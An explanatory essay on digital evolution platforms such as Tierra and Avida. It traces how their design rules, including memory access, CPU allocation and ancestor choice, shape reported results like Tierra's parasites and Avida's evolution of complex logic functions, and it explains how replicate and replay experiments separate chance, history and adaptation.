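# How digital evolution results depend on the design of Tierra, Avida and other platforms

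## What digital evolution systems are and what their results may depend on

Digital evolution is a field between biology and computer science in which researchers let small computer programs evolve. Each program, called a digital organism, copies itself inside a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. Copying errors can make offspring differ from their parents. The programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that replicate faster leave more descendants. A software system for such experiments, including its rules, is called a platform. The best known are Tierra, from around 1990, and Avida, from 1993. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023) describes Avida as the most widely used.

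A digital organism has to copy itself using its own instructions, and its fitness depends on how well it gets its genome into the next generation. In the genetic algorithms that engineers use to search for good designs, an outside program scores every candidate, copies the best and alters the copies. Ofria and Wilke, in *Avida*, also give speed as a practical reason for working with digital organisms. A desktop computer could take 10,000 of them through 20,000 generations in a day, while a similar experiment with bacteria had taken more than a decade.

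Biologists cite results from these platforms as evidence about what natural selection produces. But each platform's designers wrote its rules, and those rules may account for much of what evolved there.

### From Core War to Avida

Digital evolution grew out of Core War, a game in which players write programs in a simple machine language called Redcode. The programs run in the same simulated memory, each written to shut the other down. Programs that copied themselves did well. The physicist Steen Rasmussen saw that such programs would evolve if the copying were unreliable, and built a version of the game in which the copy instruction sometimes wrote a random instruction instead of the right one.

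Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) called this system VENUS in *Core-Evolution*; later writers call it Coreworld. Every human-written program, including an eight-instruction self-copier used as a seed, was too brittle to survive the noise and died out after some generations. In some runs, the memory then filled with a mixture of two instructions, one that copies and one that starts new processes. These kept each other going without forming anything like a separate organism. Rasmussen and his coauthors counted these mixtures as stable cooperative structures. Ofria and Wilke call the experiment a failure because programs wrote code into one another until no proper self-replicator remained.

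Soon afterwards, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described Tierra, a platform on which self-copying programs survived and diversified. Its main novelty was a memory in which no program could overwrite another living program. In 1992 Chris Adami began using Tierra to evolve arithmetic, giving a digital organism extra processor time whenever it output the sum of two numbers it had read. This worked for simple cases, but Tierra was awkward for controlled experiments, and in the summer of 1993 Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown started Avida.

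### One life in Tierra

A Tierra run starts with a single ancestor, the hand-written program from which all later digital organisms descend. It is 80 instructions long and sits in a shared memory, the "soup", which has room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* gives the fullest description and prints the ancestor line by line.

The program first measures its own length. It finds its beginning and end using templates, which are runs of no-operation instructions that only mark a place in the code. Tierra has two of these instructions, written 0 and 1, and a search for one pattern stops at its complement. The ancestor begins with the template 1111, so an instruction to search backward, followed by 0000, returns the address of the beginning. A forward search with 0001 returns the address of the end, which is marked 1110. The program subtracts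 one address from the other, gets 80, and requests a block of 80 free memory locations for its offspring. It then uses another template to jump to its copying code, which copies the genome into the block one instruction at a time. A final instruction, "divide", gives the offspring its own virtual processor.

All this takes 839 CPU cycles, where one cycle is the execution of one instruction. Each later offspring takes 813 because the parent doesn't measure itself again. Nearly all the cycles are spent on copying, which takes ten cycles per instruction copied.

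Tierra's "slicer" lets each digital organism in turn execute a number of instructions, which Ray could set in proportion to L^p, where L is the length of the genome and p is the slicer power. With p = 1, an instruction has the same chance of execution whether it belongs to a long program or a short one. Values below 1 favor short genomes, and values above 1 favor long ones. A "reaper" starts killing programs when the soup is 80 percent full, at about 375 digital organisms, each time removing the program at the head of a queue. Newborns join at the back and programs that make execution errors move forward, so the reaper mainly kills old programs and those that make errors.

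Tierra's memory protection only stops programs from writing over each other's code. Any program can still read and run its neighbors' code, which allowed the evolution of parasites that use a neighbor's copying code to reproduce.

### One life in Avida

Avida keeps digital organisms separate by giving each one its own memory and virtual processor. Its world has a fixed number of cells, usually arranged on a grid, and each cell holds at most one organism. Genomes are built from an instruction set that has 26 instructions by default, though Adami used 28 in the experiments in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*. The ancestor in those experiments was 20 instructions long and could only replicate.

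To reproduce, an Avida organism first extends its memory to make room for a child. It then runs a copy instruction in a loop, which copies the genome into the new space piece by piece, and a "divide" instruction splits off the child. Division fails if the parent has executed less than half of its own code or copied into less than half of the child's. The child goes into a nearby cell and kills any occupant, and in the default setup organisms die only this way.

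Avida differs from other platforms in rewarding organisms for computation. A digital organism can read random 32-bit numbers, compute with them and output a result. If the result matches one of nine logic functions, the organism has performed a task, and Avida rewards it with processor time. The only logic instruction is NAND, which gives 0 where both input bits are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Organisms must build every other logic operation from NAND. For instance, x NAND x is NOT x. The hardest of the nine tasks is EQU, which gives 1 wherever two bits agree. According to Ofria and Wilke, it requires at least 19 coordinated instructions.

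Avida rewards organisms with merit, a number that sets each one's share of CPU time. An organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same period. Avida recalculates merit only when an organism divides, so a reward speeds up the organism's next round of reproduction and its child's first. Avida measures time in updates, and the average organism executes 30 instructions per update.

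Avida determines whether a genome has performed a task from its output alone, and that output depends on the numbers it receives as input. Whether a genome "can do" a task therefore also depends on those inputs. Ortega and colleagues describe a genome that performed one set of tasks under six of eight random seeds, a different set under the seventh and none under the eighth.

### What a designer has to choose

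Evolution by natural selection requires only replication, variation and differences in fitness, so it does not determine either life history. The designer must decide the rest, which involves at least eight choices.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction set | Tierra's 32 instructions carry no numbers. Redcode instructions do, so by Ray's count the language has about 10^11 distinct ones. |
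| Memory access | A Tierra program can run its neighbor's code. An Avida program, by default, cannot even read it. |
| CPU time | A slicer power above 1 gives long genomes more cycles per instruction than short ones. |
| Death | A newborn in Avida can replace a random neighbor or the oldest one. |
| Rewards | Avida's default environment pays for nine logic tasks; another that comes with the software pays for 78. |
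| Mutation operators (the rules that alter genomes) | Tierra flips single bits. Avida can also insert or delete whole instructions. |
| Population layout | Each Avida cell has eight neighbors on the grid, or every cell neighbors every other. |
| Ancestor | Ray started from 80 instructions, Adami from 20. |

Some seemingly minor design choices affect evolution, including the rule for which organism a newborn replaces. Ofria and Wilke note that when newborns replace a random neighbor, about half of all digital organisms die before producing any offspring, including some with good genomes. When newborns replace the oldest neighbor, nearly every organism has a chance to reproduce, and evolution runs faster.

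### Ways of depending on the platform

A result can depend on a parameter's value even when the rules stay the same. Ray ran Tierra at eight mutation rates, each half the one before. When mutation affected every individual in each generation, or every second one, the population often died out. Genomes shrank fastest at one in four, and the richest mixture of coexisting types appeared at one in eight or one in sixteen. A report from any single setting would have given a different picture of what Tierra does. A parameter's value sometimes hardly matters, but it can also determine how much other conditions matter. In Coreworld, Rasmussen and colleagues found that some settings led to the same features whatever the starting memory, while under others evolution was extremely sensitive to it. Checking whether a result depends on a parameter is tedious but simple, since it only requires running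 the system at different values.

Dependence on a rule is harder to notice because adjusting numerical settings won't reveal it. In default Avida, programs can't access each other's code, so an experimenter could try every mutation rate and never see a Tierra-style parasite. Someone who knew only Avida might conclude that this kind of parasitism is rare in evolution. To discover the dependence, the experimenter has to notice the rule and replace it.

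Results may also depend on the substrate, which is the language and virtual hardware (or, in bacteria, the chemistry) that turn a genome into behavior. Adami compares instruction sets to different chemistries and reports that swapping one for another can markedly change how populations behave, especially how readily they adapt. But a new instruction set changes only part of the substrate, because the genome is still a string of commands that a processor executes in order. A result that needs only this feature will hold under every instruction set but may still fail in a living cell.

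How much these design choices matter depends on the claim. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, reports the best-known Avida experiment. According to Ofria and Wilke's summary, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU when Avida also rewarded eight simpler tasks, but none of another 50 did when it rewarded only EQU.

One conclusion from this is that a function as complicated as EQU can evolve by mutation and selection. A single run in which EQU evolves is enough to establish that, provided a bug didn't produce the result, and results from other platforms can't refute it. The claim is modest, but it contradicts the view that such evolution is impossible.

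Whether EQU usually evolves is more sensitive to the experiment's design. Just under half of the populations evolved it after some 17,000 generations, and more time or a different mutation rate could raise or lower that share. The size of the evolved functions is even more sensitive. The evolved versions of EQU needed a median of 28 instructions, but that number is specific to this instruction set, and adding a ready-made EQU command could reduce it to almost nothing.

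Lenski and colleagues explain their results by concluding that complex functions evolve by building on simpler ones that selection already favored. This explanation could hold even on platforms where every number came out differently, so it is the most valuable of the four claims, but it also needs the most evidence. The complex function evolved in 23 populations when simpler functions were rewarded and in 0 when they were not. This is strong support inside Avida, because the two groups differed only in their rewards. It doesn't show what would happen where the simpler functions are less useful for building the complex one, or where nobody has set up rewards for them.

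### Two expectations

All known life presumably belongs to one family tree, so biologists have a sample of one and can't tell which features of life are general and which are peculiar to Earth. Ray built Tierra in the hope of providing a second, independent case of evolution, even if a synthetic one. Features found in both cases would be candidates for general features of life. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, quote the biologist John Maynard Smith making the same point.

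A skeptic expects the results from each artificial world to reflect little more than its own rules. Adami, though a founder of Avida, describes how this could happen. Modelers adjust their settings until the patterns look interesting, and those settings then become the standard, so you often "get what you select for". His remedy was to keep Avida simple and to check its results against theory wherever theoretical predictions were available.

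Much of what happened in Tierra surprised Ray, its designer. For example, nobody wrote parasites into it. Such surprises show that the designer didn't put a result in on purpose, but the result may still depend on a single rule. Ray acknowledged that Tierra had worked at the first attempt, with the first instruction set and the first ancestor, so he did not know which of its features evolution needed. He also suspected that "what we see is what we know", so that an ecologist looking into the soup would find ecology there.

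Coreworld and Tierra both put self-copying code into a shared memory and subjected it to random errors. Coreworld lost its replicators, while Tierra went on producing new ones for billions of instructions. For Tierra, Ray had changed the memory protection, the way programs find each other's code and the size of the instruction set together, so comparing the two systems can't show which change made the difference.

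## Tracing Tierra's parasites to its memory rules

The first check on a digital evolution result is to list the rules it depends on. This can be done without a new experiment if the available description is detailed enough to trace the result through the machine one instruction at a time. Tierra's parasites are a good example because they are the platform's best-known result and Ray printed the ancestor's whole genome.

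### One flipped bit

The ancestor's 80 instructions fall into three parts. Instructions 0 to 22 measure the genome. Instructions 23 to 39 request memory, call the copying code and divide. Instructions 40 to 74 are the copying code, which Ray calls the copy procedure, and the end marker follows them. The copy procedure begins with the template 1100 and the end marker is 1110, so the two differ only in the third digit.

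Tierra stores each instruction as five bits, and its two no-operation instructions differ only in the last bit. If a copying error flips that bit in instruction 42, the third instruction of the copy template, the template becomes 1110, the same as the end marker. When the mutant measures itself, it searches forward for 1110, finds it 35 instructions too early and calculates its length as 45. It therefore requests only 45 memory locations for its offspring.

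Next it calls the copy procedure by searching for 1100. Its genome no longer contains that pattern, so the search continues into the surrounding memory and stops at the copy template of an ordinary organism nearby. The mutant's processor then executes the neighbor's copying code. But the processor's registers, which hold the numbers it is working with, still contain the mutant's address and the length 45, so the neighbor's code copies the first 45 instructions of the mutant. A "return" instruction at the end of the procedure sends the processor back to the mutant's code, and the mutant divides.

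The offspring, which Ray named 0045aaa, has no copy procedure. It can still measure itself, request memory and divide, but it can reproduce only by running the copying code of a neighbor, its host. *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (Ray, 1998) includes a debugger display of one such parasite. The parasite's genome starts at address 12595, but its processor is executing the instruction at 12572, inside another organism, with seven instructions left to copy.

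This parasite uses its own CPU time and leaves the host's code unchanged, so it harms the host only by being a fast competitor. Just one of the ancestor's 400 bits produces 0045aaa when flipped, but a full soup has around 900 births per million executed instructions, so the mutation soon appears. Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million instructions. In a sample log in the manual, 0045aaa appears after about four million, or ten generations.

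### What the parasite needs

The parasite depends first on an ancestor built like Ray's. If he had chosen an end marker that differed from 1100 by two bits, this mutation would have taken two flips and probably appeared much later. The order of the ancestor's parts matters too. The copy procedure comes last, so an organism that cuts itself short loses exactly the part it can borrow. This layout affected which lengths evolved. Ray's collection of saved genotypes contained 191 of length 45, but only seven of length 44 and seven of length 46.

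Parasites might still evolve from a different ancestor, since any organism that places its own end before its copy procedure could become one. So the ancestor explains the parasite's length and early arrival better than why parasites evolve at all.

Tierra's memory rules are harder to do without. An organism may write only in its own block and in one it has requested for its offspring, but it may run code anywhere, and its template searches can extend into other organisms. Tierra also frees a dead organism's memory without erasing the code, so other organisms can still run it. Ray suspected that parasites scramble genomes because they can't distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code. The scrambling is so thorough that evolution continued when he switched off every kind of mutation, unless he also required organisms to breed true.

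If Tierra forbade organisms to execute each other's code, the parasite's call would fail and it would leave no offspring. Taylor and Hallam built Cosmos, a platform with this restriction, which they describe in *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs*. They modeled its programs on cells, which do not run their neighbors' genes. According to *The COSMOS Environment*, the platform's design document, organisms communicate only by passing messages. In three long runs, one of which executed an estimated three to four billion instructions, the genomes in the population at any moment were all roughly the same length, and no short parasites appeared.

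Taylor and Hallam expected this, and they warn against reading much into three exploratory runs. Cosmos also differed from Tierra in its language, in its spatial layout and in making organisms collect the energy they need for CPU time, any of which might affect parasites. Nor did it fully exclude foreign code, since an organism that picks up a message can, under certain conditions, run it as part of its own program. A cleaner test would change only Tierra's permission to execute other organisms' code. But the step-by-step account already shows why 0045aaa could not reproduce without that permission, and no substitute appeared in Cosmos over a much longer period than Tierra needed.

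Taylor and Hallam conclude that Tierra's parasites are due in large part to the design of its language, in which a jump can land in a neighboring program as easily as in another part of the same one. They cite Jakob Skipper, who also thought that the ability to execute remote code was essential to the parasites that evolved in his own platform, Computer Zoo.

Loosening the rules would also remove the parasites, by killing their hosts. Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, explain that when mutating programs have no write protection, a single broken organism can write over parts of hundreds of others before it dies, and in time the whole population goes extinct. So Tierra's parasites depend on rules that let organisms use each other's code but not write over it.

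The search limit also matters. Ray generally let a template search extend 200 to 400 instructions, or two and a half to five times the ancestor's length. A limit short enough to keep parasites out would also have broken the ancestor, which must search across more than 50 instructions to find its own end marker. A parasite searches about the same distance to reach the copy procedure of a host lying directly after it.

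The search limit keeps parasites in check. When parasites are common and hosts scarce, most parasites have no copy procedure within range. Their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and hosts recover as the parasites die. Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey. If a search could cover the whole soup, every parasite could use the copy procedures of a few surviving hosts, and this check would weaken or disappear. Ray raised the limit to 10,000 in his longest runs, but he also allocated CPU time differently in them, and he studied the ecology in detail only in runs that favored small genomes.

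The need for a nearby host can affect results that seem unrelated to parasitism. Standish asked in *Tierra's missing neutrality* why mutations that leave an organism's behavior unchanged were rarer among Tierra's successful organisms than their supply would predict. He answered that a new parasite variant often has no available host within reach, even if it behaves just like its parent. He found the same shortage in a separate model where parasites could reproduce only beside a host. This makes the explanation plausible, though a run of Tierra without parasites would test it more directly.

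Finally, the CPU rule must not penalize small size. If every organism gets the same number of cycles, a parasite that copies 45 instructions instead of 80 reproduces in little more than half the time. If CPU time is proportional to genome length, the parasite loses this advantage but still depends on hosts. Ray reports that small parasites proliferated when the rule favored small genomes, whereas genomes usually kept growing when it favored large ones.

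### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Parasites started an arms race that took about a billion executed instructions. Organisms 79 instructions long came to dominate some populations, and parasites repeatedly failed to invade them. When Ray placed the parasite 0045aaa between two of these organisms, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it persisted indefinitely beside the ancestor. Ray doesn't explain how this immunity works, but parasitism is possible only because template searches give parasites access to other organisms' code. A parasite of 51 instructions later overcame the immunity, though 14 others of the same length could not.

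Hyper-parasites exploited the fact that Tierra protects an organism's memory but not its registers, which any code its processor runs can change. A hyper-parasite's copy procedure jumps back into its own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the caller. When a parasite calls the procedure, the loop measures the hyper-parasite again and puts its address and length into the parasite's registers. From then on, the parasite spends its own CPU time copying the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites couldn't do this if Tierra restored an organism's registers whenever its processor returned from foreign code, or forced the processor to return.

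Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Among these, Ray found organisms of 61 instructions that could reproduce only in groups, and he called them social. Such an organism restarts its loop by jumping to a template at the end of a genome. If a relative sits just before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that relative's genome, and execution continues into the beginning of the organism that jumped. This works because Tierra stores genomes in a single line of memory and doesn't stop a processor from running out of one and into the next. Sharing jumps this way helped these organisms shrink, so the arrangement also depended on a CPU rule that favored small genomes.

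The same open border also allowed cheaters. One cheater, 27 instructions long, captured the processor as it passed between two social organisms and made it copy the cheater instead. This can happen only if the allocation rule lets an unrelated organism occupy the space between two relatives. If Tierra reserved the space beside each organism for its own offspring, it would be much harder for cheaters to get between them.

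Immunity, hyper-parasitism, sociality and cheating all depend on the rule that lets a processor execute other organisms' code, and most of them arose in response to something that rule had already produced. They therefore shouldn't be counted as four separate demonstrations that rich ecologies emerge by themselves.

### Parasites by design in Avida

By default, Avida prevents parasites like Tierra's by closing off each organism's code to other organisms. Ofria and colleagues mention special instruction sets that lift this restriction, but they did not use them in their experiments.

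Avida got parasites later, and an encyclopedia entry by ISAL, the International Society for Artificial Life, credits Luis Zaman with introducing them. An Avida parasite is a self-copying program that lives inside a host and runs alongside the host's own program. The software gives it a fixed share of the host's CPU time, usually 80 percent. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* states that free-living organisms in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, nor parasites into free-living organisms.

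The designers also chose which hosts a parasite can infect. A parasite can enter a host if the two perform at least one task in common. Fortuna and colleagues compare this rule to a scheme from disease genetics in which a parasite's virulence gene has to match a susceptibility gene in the host. They note that experimenters can use other schemes.

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, used these parasites to test whether an arms race makes hosts more complex. They ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. Every run began with a host that could perform only NOT, and in the parasite runs they injected 400 parasites after 2,000 updates. Harder tasks earned no greater reward, unlike in the experiment by Lenski and his coauthors. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.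 The 50 populations with parasites include 12 in which the parasites eventually died out.

A host can escape its parasites by switching to a task that they don't perform. The parasites evolved to perform four or five tasks each, so they could still infect hosts that returned to an old task. Hosts therefore had to evolve new tasks to escape, which kept the two populations from cycling between two easy ones. To test whether the parasites had to keep evolving, Zaman and colleagues froze the mix of parasite genotypes from halfway through each original run and exposed new host populations to it. In another treatment, they replayed the recorded changes in the parasites, so the parasites changed over time but no longer responded to the hosts. Both treatments produced more complex hosts than runs without parasites, but less complex ones than full coevolution.

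These comparisons are good evidence about cause and effect inside Avida. They are weaker evidence about whether parasites generally make their hosts more complex, because under Avida's infection rule a host's escape depends on which tasks it performs. Of the nine tasks, only NOT and NAND need a single NAND operation. Once parasites can perform both, a host has to take up a harder task to escape. If the rule instead matched hosts and parasites by a feature unrelated to tasks, parasites might change their hosts just as quickly without making them any better at logic. Replacing the infection rule would show whether the result depends on it.

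### What each kind of parasite is evidence for

Tierra's parasites evolved without being planned, so they can be evidence about how parasitism begins. They support the claim that where replicators can use each other's copying machinery and shorter genomes reproduce faster, some lineages will lose their own machinery and rely on their neighbors'. Computer Zoo and the absence of short parasites from Cosmos both fit this claim. Whether these conditions hold in nature depends on the case. Taylor and Hallam grant that direct execution might resemble interactions among self-copying RNA molecules early in the history of life, but they think it is a poor model of cells, which don't share their genetic code. Tierra therefore can't show that parasitism is a usual outcome of evolution.

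Avida's parasites can't provide evidence about how parasites originate, because the experimenter puts them in and they cannot evolve from anything else. They are much better for studying how parasites affect their hosts, because the experimenter can add, remove or freeze them without changing the rest of the platform.

In both Tierra and Avida, hosts stayed more diverse when parasites were present. With mutation off, Ray started a Tierra soup with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the parasite 0045aaa added, 16 size classes survived, counting the parasite. In Avida, Zaman and colleagues traced the hosts alive at the end of each run back to their last common ancestor. Without parasites, that ancestor typically lived 70 percent of the way through the run. In runs where parasites persisted, it lived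 3 percent of the way through, so separate host lineages had coexisted almost from the start. Ray's comparison is a single pair of runs, and the two studies measured diversity differently. Still, Tierra's parasite borrows code and Avida's takes CPU time, so this effect seems to depend less on one platform's memory rules than the origin of parasites does.

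## Measuring how much outcomes vary by chance, history and ancestor

Tracing a result through a platform's rules shows what the result requires, but not how often it occurs when those requirements are met. Any comparison between two designs depends on that frequency. When Lenski and his coauthors rewarded simpler tasks as well as EQU, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. If someone ran that experiment once on each of two identical copies of Avida, there would be about a 50% chance that only one population would evolve EQU (2 × 0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50), and the difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of the software.

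### How many runs a comparison needs

Smaller differences between platforms take more replicate runs to detect. Suppose EQU evolves in 46 percent of runs on one platform, and an experimenter wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a different rate on another at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the other platform's true rate is 86 percent, the experimenter needs about 20 runs on each platform. If it is 66 percent, the number rises to about 90, and if it is 56 percent, to about 390. Many Avida experiments use ten runs per setting, which is enough to detect only large effects. With ten runs in each of two settings, even four successes in one and none in the other could be due to chance.

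Detecting rare outcomes takes far more runs. Digital organisms in Avida, for example, can evolve associative learning in a path-following task. At each turn an organism reads a number, and it has to learn during its lifetime which number means left and which means right. Ferguson (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, reports that Pontes and colleagues had earlier seen no learning evolve in 50 runs on fully random paths. Ferguson ran 4,000 populations on random paths, and learning evolved in 50 of them, or 1.25 percent. At that rate, an experiment with 50 runs has a 53 percent chance of producing no learners. Ferguson also treated wrong moves more leniently, which may have helped, but chance alone could explain why the earlier runs produced no learning.

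None of the 50 populations that Lenski and his coauthors rewarded for EQU alone evolved it. Zero successes in 50 runs rules out only true success rates above about 6 percent, so this result doesn't prove that EQU never evolves without rewards for simpler tasks. The difference from the 23 populations that evolved EQU with those rewards is still much too large to be due to chance.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

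Replicates that start from the same ancestor differ only by chance, so measuring how much the starting point matters requires several ancestors and several replicates of each. Michael Travisano and colleagues introduced this design in 1995 with the bacterium *E. coli*, as Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) describe in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*. Twelve populations first evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. The researchers then took three clones from each and let all 36 evolve for another 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar.

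Travisano and colleagues divided the outcome of the second phase into three parts. Adaptation is the change in the overall average. Chance is the spread among populations with the same ancestor. History is the spread among groups with different ancestors, beyond what chance would produce anyway. A small invented example shows the arithmetic, with three ancestors that each found three populations:

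| Ancestor | Trait at the start | Trait in its three populations at the end | Group average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 7 |

The overall average rises from 2 to 6, so adaptation is 4. The variance within each group is 1, and chance is its square root, also 1. The variance of the three group averages is also 1, but part of that is due to chance, since averages of three noisy values would differ even if the ancestors were identical. The expected amount is the chance variance divided by the number of replicates, or 1/3. Subtracting it leaves 2/3, and the square root, 0.82, is the contribution of history. The ancestors started with a spread of 1, so most of their original differences remain. If all three groups had ended with an average of 6, the second phase would have erased the effect of history.

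In the bacteria, 1,000 generations on maltose largely erased the differences in fitness that had built up on glucose. Cell size, which selection did not act on directly, still depended heavily on the ancestor. Travisano and colleagues speculated that after a much longer first phase, even strong selection might not erase the "footprint of history".

### Lengthening the history

Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, applied the method to Avida by moving adapted populations into new environments. The populations adapted quickly, but their history continued to affect their fitness. When the new environment resembled the old one, adaptation was slower and history affected fitness more. Populations soon lost computations that no longer earned a reward, and populations that had evolved few computations in the old environment failed to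 acquire them in the new one.

Bundy, Ofria and Lenski then tested the speculation about longer histories. They started ten populations from one 100-instruction ancestor that could only replicate. The populations evolved for 500,000 updates, or about 66,000 generations, while Avida rewarded 38 logic functions. From each population they took the most abundant genotype after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, which gave them 30 new ancestors with shallow, intermediate or deep histories.

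Each of the 30 founded ten populations in each of two new environments. These 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates. The "Overlapping" environment rewarded the 38 old functions and 38 new ones, while the "Orthogonal" environment rewarded only the new ones.

In the Overlapping environment, deeper histories had a larger effect on fitness. Adaptation contributed several times as much as a shallow history, but a deep history contributed as much as adaptation or slightly more. In the Orthogonal environment, deeper histories also left larger differences, but adaptation contributed about the same amount at every depth. Within a few thousand updates, its contribution exceeded that of even the deepest history.

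The likely reason is that the Overlapping environment still rewarded functions the populations had already evolved. Populations with a deep history began with high and very unequal fitness and could keep it. Bundy and colleagues conclude that deep history constrained adaptation where the environments were similar, but they measure adaptation as the fitness gained in the second phase. Populations that had already evolved many of the 38 old functions had fewer rewards left to gain, so their smaller gains don't show that they had become worse at evolving.

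Genome length behaved differently, rising slightly in seven populations and falling slightly in three during the first phase. In the second phase, adaptation contributed little or nothing in either environment, and nearly all the variation in length came from chance and history. The deeper the history, the larger its share. So if two platforms were each started from a single ancestor, much of the difference in genome length between them might come from the ancestors.

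Bundy and colleagues tested whether the effect of depth differed between the two environments by calculating one number for each of the ten original populations, combining the results of its 60 descendants. All ten showed a difference in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. The sample size is ten because populations with a common history are not independent evidence about history, so each original population should count as one replicate.

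The platform also affects how much outcomes vary by chance. These worlds held at most 3,600 organisms, and newborns replaced others at random. A larger world or a different replacement rule would change how far replicates diverge.

### Replaying a run from different points

Dividing variation among chance, history and ancestor shows that history matters, but not which events mattered. To identify those events, researchers save a population's state at several times and restart evolution from each one with new random numbers. If a trait evolves in 10 percent of replays from one point and in 60 percent from a later point, something that happened between the two points made it more likely. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" in this way but thought the experiment impossible.

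In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) explain when replays are worth running. If all 50 replicates from the original ancestor find a solution, the outcome doesn't depend on any special history, so replays will add little. If only one does, its history probably contains an event that raised the odds, and replays can find that event. The paper recommends saving the whole population, including the organisms' positions, because restarting from a sample biases the results. In a simple model in Ferguson's dissertation, shuffling the positions alone lowered the chance of the next advance.

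Bryson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Potential of Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, used short replays to study how EQU evolves. Each replay started with a single organism from a population's line of descent in an empty world and ran for 10,000 updates, or about 1,000 generations. Bryson ran ten replays per genotype. According to Ferguson, the chance of evolving EQU rose by 50 percentage points or more at several points along the line of descent. With ten replays per genotype, a single jump of that size is weak evidence, since a rise from two successes to seven, for instance, would not be statistically significant. The method is better at finding promising stretches of a lineage than at identifying one decisive mutation.

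Ferguson used 50 replays per genotype to study how associative learning evolved. In a first experiment, in which every path had a left turn before any right turn, 16 of 200 populations evolved associative learning. Ferguson chose four lineages, replayed evolution from every 50th step of each, and then from every step in the stretch where the odds of evolving associative learning rose most. A step is one change of genotype between parent and offspring, usually a single mutation. Each replay ran only for the time remaining in the original run. Later starting points therefore had less time, so longer runs couldn't explain a rise in success.

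In one lineage, the chance of evolving learning passed 50 percent at step 432, fell back to 20 percent by step 480 and jumped to 92 percent at step 484. Learning didn't appear until step 537. The fall came from mutations that dismantled still-unused code for storing the left-turn number. The mutation at step 484 had no effect on fitness when it occurred, but it made an instruction redundant, so a later mutation could turn that instruction into a right turn without breaking anything. In another lineage, the largest rise, 64 percentage points, came from a mutation that temporarily destroyed a partial ability to learn.

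Ferguson had chosen three of these lineages because they were the shortest to evolve learning, which might have made them unusual. The follow-up therefore replayed all 50 lineages that had evolved learning among the 4,000 populations on random paths. In every lineage, the largest single-step increase in the odds was at least 20 percentage points. These increases averaged 42 points, and the highest was 88.

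Some of the smaller jumps may be noise. With 50 replays from each step, chance gives the difference between two neighboring steps a standard deviation of up to 10 points. The largest of some 50 such differences could easily reach 20 points even if the underlying probability had not changed. A typical jump of around 40 points is much too large to be explained by chance.

Of the 50 decisive steps, 28 had no significant effect on fitness, 21 raised it and one lowered it, so tracking fitness alone would have missed most of them. Ferguson and Lalejini found that in genetic programming, a kind of genetic algorithm that evolves programs, a population's chance of eventually solving the problem could also rise without a rise in fitness. This makes the pattern less likely to be peculiar to Avida.

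Ferguson also replayed ten lineages that never evolved learning. One had reached a 46 percent chance of evolving it and then lost that chance. If the experiment had consisted of that run alone, it would have seemed that learning could not evolve under those rules.

The size of the jumps may still depend on Avida. Zachary Blount and colleagues did the first experiment of this kind with *E. coli*, restarting evolution from frozen samples of a population that had evolved to feed on citrate. By Ferguson's account, the largest rise between neighboring samples was from 0 of 30 replays to 4 of 30, over 500 generations. Ferguson notes that a 100-instruction Avida genome has about 9,000 possible single mutations, while *E. coli* has more than 13 million possible substitutions alone. A particular useful mutation is therefore much easier to reach in Avida. The learning replays also started with a whole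 population of identical copies, which removed the risk that each new mutation would disappear while it was still rare.

### The ancestor as part of history

All ten of Bundy, Ofria and Lenski's original populations descended from the same ancestor, so their measure of history covers only differences that arose after the start and leaves out the ancestor's influence. Most other Avida experiments also begin with a hand-written program. If that program happens to be unusually good at evolving, results that seem to apply to evolution in general might be specific to it.

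In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze searched random genomes for ancestors instead of writing them by hand. They generated a billion genomes at each of three lengths and checked which could produce offspring that could also reproduce. They found 6 of these replicators with 8 instructions, 58 with 15 and 106 with 30. They then started ten populations from each replicator and let them evolve for 1,000 generations, with selection only for faster replication. Most more than doubled their fitness, but about 3 percent did not, and LaBar and his coauthors called these evolutionarily sterile.

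They also tested whether the 58 replicators with 15 instructions could evolve any of Avida's nine standard tasks within 10,000 generations. All 58 did so in at least one of their ten populations. The hand-written ancestor of the same length did worse than all of them. Only one of its ten populations evolved any tasks, and that one evolved two.

Organisms in Avida can therefore evolve without an unusually evolvable hand-written ancestor. The test doesn't show that hand-written ancestors are generally poor starting points, because the one it used was short and already copied itself efficiently. Bryson's ancestors, by contrast, had 50 or 100 instructions, most of them blank filler that mutations could turn into something useful.

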